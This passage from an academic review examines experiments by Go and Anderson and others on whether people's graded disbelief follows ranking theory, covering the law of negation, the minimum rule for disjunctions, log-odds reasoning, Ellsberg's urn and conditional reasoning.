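The third experiment tested the law of negation by asking for ranks of both a proposition and its negation. Most students obeyed the law when they judged temperatures, Tom's taste in music and the future value of a house in Toronto. But when they imagined holding 900 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, many broke the law by saying that they would be surprised to win and surprised to lose.

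There are only two outcomes here, and disbelieving both breaks the law of negation, so the result counts against ranking theory as a description of what people do. The lottery paradox is a different problem because it concerns beliefs about many single tickets.

Go and Anderson suggest that people are sceptical about gambling in particular. The students may instead have taken "surprising" to mean "less than certain". Neither winning (probability 0.9) nor losing (0.1) is certain, so on that reading both should get a positive number, as they do when surprise is measured by surprisal.

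The later urn experiments give some support to this second explanation. In the sixth experiment, students ranked draws from an urn of red, black and yellow balls. "Red" and "black or yellow" cover every case, so at least one of them should have rank 0. Yet the median rank for this urn was 3, with no significant difference between the propositions. Many students therefore probably broke the law of negation here too, although Go and Anderson describe the lottery as the only exception. If so, people may break the law whenever a question draws attention to numerical chances.

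### Averaging instead of taking the minimum

By the minimum rule, "A or B" should be exactly as surprising as the less surprising of A and B. The median ranks in the first two experiments were:

| A or B | Group | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Urdu | Online | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| | Laboratory | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| −9 to 0°C or 1 to 10°C | Online | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| | Laboratory | 5 | 1 | 2 |
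| Jazz or opera | Online | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| | Laboratory | 4 | 7 | 6 |

If everyone had followed the rule, the median for "A or B" could not have been higher than the lower of the other two medians. It was higher in five of the six rows.

Go and Anderson conclude that people average, but averaging describes the group better than it describes each person. In the first experiment, 39% of the answers equalled the minimum, 35% equalled the maximum and 27% lay in between. The 39% overstates how many people applied the minimum rule, because about a quarter of the pairs had equal ranks, which makes the minimum and the maximum the same. In the third experiment, which used pairs that differed more, 31% of the answers equalled the minimum, 16% equalled the maximum and 37% lay in between.

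These answers do not fit probability theory any better. "Spanish or Urdu" is true whenever "Spanish" is true, so it must be at least as probable. A person who finds it more surprising than "Spanish" has made a mistake under either theory.

The mistake is also more basic than the failure of closure in the lottery and preface paradoxes. Suppose someone gives the ranks 5, 10 and 8 in the first row. At a threshold of 6, she believes that the Quebecer speaks neither Spanish nor Urdu, but she does not believe that he speaks no Spanish. She fails to accept something that follows from a single belief, which cannot happen with a Lockean threshold.

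Averaging could not replace the minimum rule in a theory of rational belief. If losing the lottery has rank 4 and winning has rank 0, the average gives "win or lose" rank 2, although it is certain to be true. The result would also depend on how a person groups the possibilities. With ranks 0, 4 and 8, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives (2 + 8)/2 = 5, while starting with the last two gives (0 + 6)/2 = 3.

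The wording may explain some of the answers. "Tom enjoys singing along to jazz or opera" can suggest that he enjoys both, which would be at least as surprising as the more surprising of the two. But that reading cannot explain the answers about Quebec, where the person speaks only one language. The rule fit the answers about temperatures best, perhaps because "−9 to 0 or 1 to 10" is easy to see as a single range.

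The simplest practical remedy is to ask people only about the separate possibilities and let a program apply the minimum rule. However, the rule does not describe how people judge "A or B", so their beliefs are no longer guaranteed to be closed under logical consequence.

### Adding is easier than multiplying

People also average when judging quantities other than ranks. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) note that people typically combine several pieces of information by adding them with different weights, whereas many rules of probability require multiplication. They suggest that this mismatch may help explain some well-known errors in judging probabilities.

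One such error is base-rate neglect, in which people pay too little attention to how common something is. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, tested whether it shrinks when people can add. In one of their problems, 1% of people have a disease. A test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 30% of those who do not. The probability that someone with a positive result has the disease is

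(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03.

With odds, one multiplies the starting odds of about 1/100 by 3, because a positive result is three times as likely with the disease as without it, and gets about 3/100. With base-10 logarithms, one adds instead, and −2 + 0.48 = −1.52 corresponds to the same odds. L-conditioning likewise adds a shift to a two-sided rank.

Thirty students solved 18 such problems in each format without pen and paper. Half of them received only an explanation of the scale, while the others also learned the calculation. Another 36 students each used one format and practised on 180 problems with feedback. The table shows how often their answers were exactly right:

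| Preparation | Probabilities | Odds | Logarithms of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the scale | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Instruction in the calculation | 3% | 53% | 85% |
| Practice with feedback | 4% | 35% | 73% |

The logarithms helped even before instruction. The median answer was 0.70 with probabilities and 0.47 with logarithms, compared with a correct median of 0.40. The comparison between logarithms and odds is the most informative, because the two formats differ only in whether the student adds two numbers or multiplies them.

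Kern-Isberner and colleagues cite this experiment when they argue that ranks may be easier to use than probabilities. It supports only part of their case. The students added logarithms of exact chances rather than whole-number ranks, and they never had to apply the minimum rule. Students who had not learned the calculation mostly seem to have averaged the two logarithms instead of adding them.

In a third experiment by Juslin and colleagues, changing the format alone did not help. Students judged the probability that a patient had two unrelated viruses. Before instruction, they rated the combination as more probable than one of its parts in 18% of cases with probabilities and 25% with logarithms, a difference that was not significant. After instruction, the figures were 6.7% and 1.4%. Adding helps people who know to add, and the same may be true of Spohn's rule for conjunctions.

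### Learning chances in a game

In the fourth experiment, Go and Anderson had students play hide-and-seek against computer opponents in a house with three rooms. Each opponent chose rooms with fixed chances, such as 80%, 15% and 5%, which the students had to learn. The students played 70 turns hiding and 70 seeking against each opponent, then gave ranks and probabilities for each room.

Go and Anderson conclude that ranks matched the true chances better than stated probabilities did. This holds for the opponent who used all three rooms equally often, where about 56% of the students gave matching ranks when judging one role and 58% when judging the other, compared with 31% and 34% for probabilities. But equal chances are easier to match with ranks, because a student only has to give every room the same number, while matching probabilities have to be about a third each.

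Across all the opponents, the correlation with the true chances was 0.77 for two-sided ranks and 0.87 for probabilities. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ranks, because correlation measures how closely a relationship fits a straight line, and ranks should not rise in a straight line with probability. Still, the result gives no reason to think ranks are generally more accurate. Go and Anderson also excluded 67 students based only on errors in the students' probabilities, which probably made the remaining probabilities look better.

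The game did provide the best evidence of a logarithmic relationship between ranks and stated probabilities. The logarithmic curve explained about 55% of the variation, far more than in the everyday scenarios. Ranks may therefore follow probabilities more closely when people can observe how often things happen.

### Ellsberg's urn

The last two experiments used a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person chooses between two bets that each pay 100 dollars, and then between two more:

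| Choice | Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 1/3 |
| First | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people choose "red" and then "black or yellow", the two bets with known chances. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, because if red is more probable than black, adding the probability of yellow to both makes "red or yellow" more probable than "black or yellow". Economists call the preference for known chances ambiguity aversion.

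Ranks rule out the same pattern. If red is less surprising than black, the smaller of κ(red) and κ(yellow) cannot be greater than the smaller of κ(black) and κ(yellow), so "red or yellow" cannot be more surprising than "black or yellow".

Go and Anderson counted how many students nonetheless found red less surprising than black and "black or yellow" less surprising than "red or yellow". In the sixth experiment, the same students then made both choices between bets in each of four rounds, with imaginary money. The figure for all four rounds comes from Go and Anderson's earlier paper and counts students who chose in Ellsberg's way in at least three rounds.

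| Measure | Students showing Ellsberg's pattern |
|---|---|
| Ranks, fifth experiment | 6.4% |
| Ranks, sixth experiment | 8.6% |
| Bets, first round | 49.0% |
| Bets, over four rounds | 31.3% |

Go and Anderson also tried an urn with 1 red ball, 2 black or yellow balls, and 997 green ones. The median rank rose from 3 to 98, and the pattern appeared in 5.2% of the students' ranks. For the original urn, randomly swapping ranks among the students produced the pattern in about 21% of cases, so the pattern's rarity was not just due to which numbers people tended to use.

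Ties explain part of the difference between ranking and betting. In the fifth experiment, 41% of the students gave equal ranks in both comparisons, whereas a single round of betting forces a choice. Repeating the bets allowed students to split their choices evenly, and the pattern became less common. Go and Anderson did not ask for probabilities in this task, and any direct question that allows ties might have reduced the pattern as much as ranks did.

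The result doesn't support the minimum rule either, because someone who averages ranks would also keep red and black in the same order after adding yellow to both.

The students' ranks were almost uncorrelated with their bets (0.07 for each choice). Go and Anderson infer that bets are a poor guide to belief and that ambiguity aversion comes mostly from the betting situation. But the ranks may have left out something that mattered to the students. Ranks do not distinguish known chances from unknown ones, so a student could find red and black equally unsurprising and still prefer the bet whose chance she knew. Her ranks would then be consistent but of little use for predicting her bets.

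### Reasoning with conditionals

Most earlier psychological work on ranks concerned "if" sentences. Kern-Isberner and colleagues describe a study by Ragni and colleagues (2017) of the suppression effect, which Ruth Byrne reported in 1989. People who are told that Lisa will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one, readily conclude that she will study late there. They are much more reluctant to conclude this when they are also told that she will study there if the library is open.

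Ragni and colleagues found that reasoning with ranks does not produce this effect by itself. In this approach, both sentences are rules that normally hold. If Lisa has an essay and studies in the library, she breaks neither rule. If she has an essay and does not study there, she breaks at least the first, so the conclusion that she studies there still follows.

People evidently add the knowledge that nobody can study in a closed library. One can represent this by changing the first rule to "if Lisa has an essay and the library is open, she normally studies there" and adding "if the library is closed, she does not study there". If neither an open nor a closed library would be surprising, then her studying there and her not studying there both have rank 0, and the conclusion that she studies there no longer follows. Ranks can therefore reproduce people's answers, but this depends mostly on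 the added background knowledge.

Ragni and colleagues also tested how people reason when a rule includes a word such as "normally". They used c-representations to derive the ranks from assumed background rules. Such tests depend on both the choice of rules and the method of deriving ranks from them, so a wrong prediction does not necessarily mean that ranks are the wrong model.

Other experiments tested Spohn's idea that "if A, then B" often expresses both a belief in B given A and the view that A is a reason for B. The commuter may believe that the café will be open whether or not she wears a red coat, but "If I wear a red coat, the café will be open" still sounds odd because the coat is no reason to expect it. Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues found support for this account in how people judged the probability and acceptability of conditionals, though later work found differences between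 individuals. Kern-Isberner and colleagues call this evidence indirect, because it relies on the parallel between ranks and probabilities.

### Obstacles to asking people for ranks

Kern-Isberner and colleagues suggest that psychologists had not tested ranks directly partly because people have to think in terms of disbelief even when they want to express a belief. The students rated the difficulty as moderate, so this seems manageable.

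Two-sided ranks avoid the problem, but they follow different rules for belief and disbelief. The firmness of two beliefs determines the firmness of their conjunction. But if a person disbelieves A with rank −3 and B with rank −2, the rank of "A and B" is −3 or lower, and the two numbers do not determine its exact value.

Researchers also lack an established way to measure ranks through behavior. Psychologists have long used bets to measure probabilities, but nobody has developed a comparable experiment based on giving up a series of beliefs. Go and Anderson relied on direct reports and left belief revision for future research, so their experiments did not test conditional ranks or ranking conditionalization, the parts of the theory that require distances between ranks.

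Finally, the scale has no natural divisions between 0 and infinity. An experimenter can call probabilities below 0.3 low and those above 0.7 high, but ranks have no common unit for such labels. Go and Anderson see an advantage in letting people choose a range that suits them. This works well for comparing one person's answers, but it makes averages across people hard to interpret. An experimenter could ask everyone to rank the same reference event and divide each person's other ranks by their rank for that event, but the results would share a unit only if everyone disbelieved the event equally firmly.
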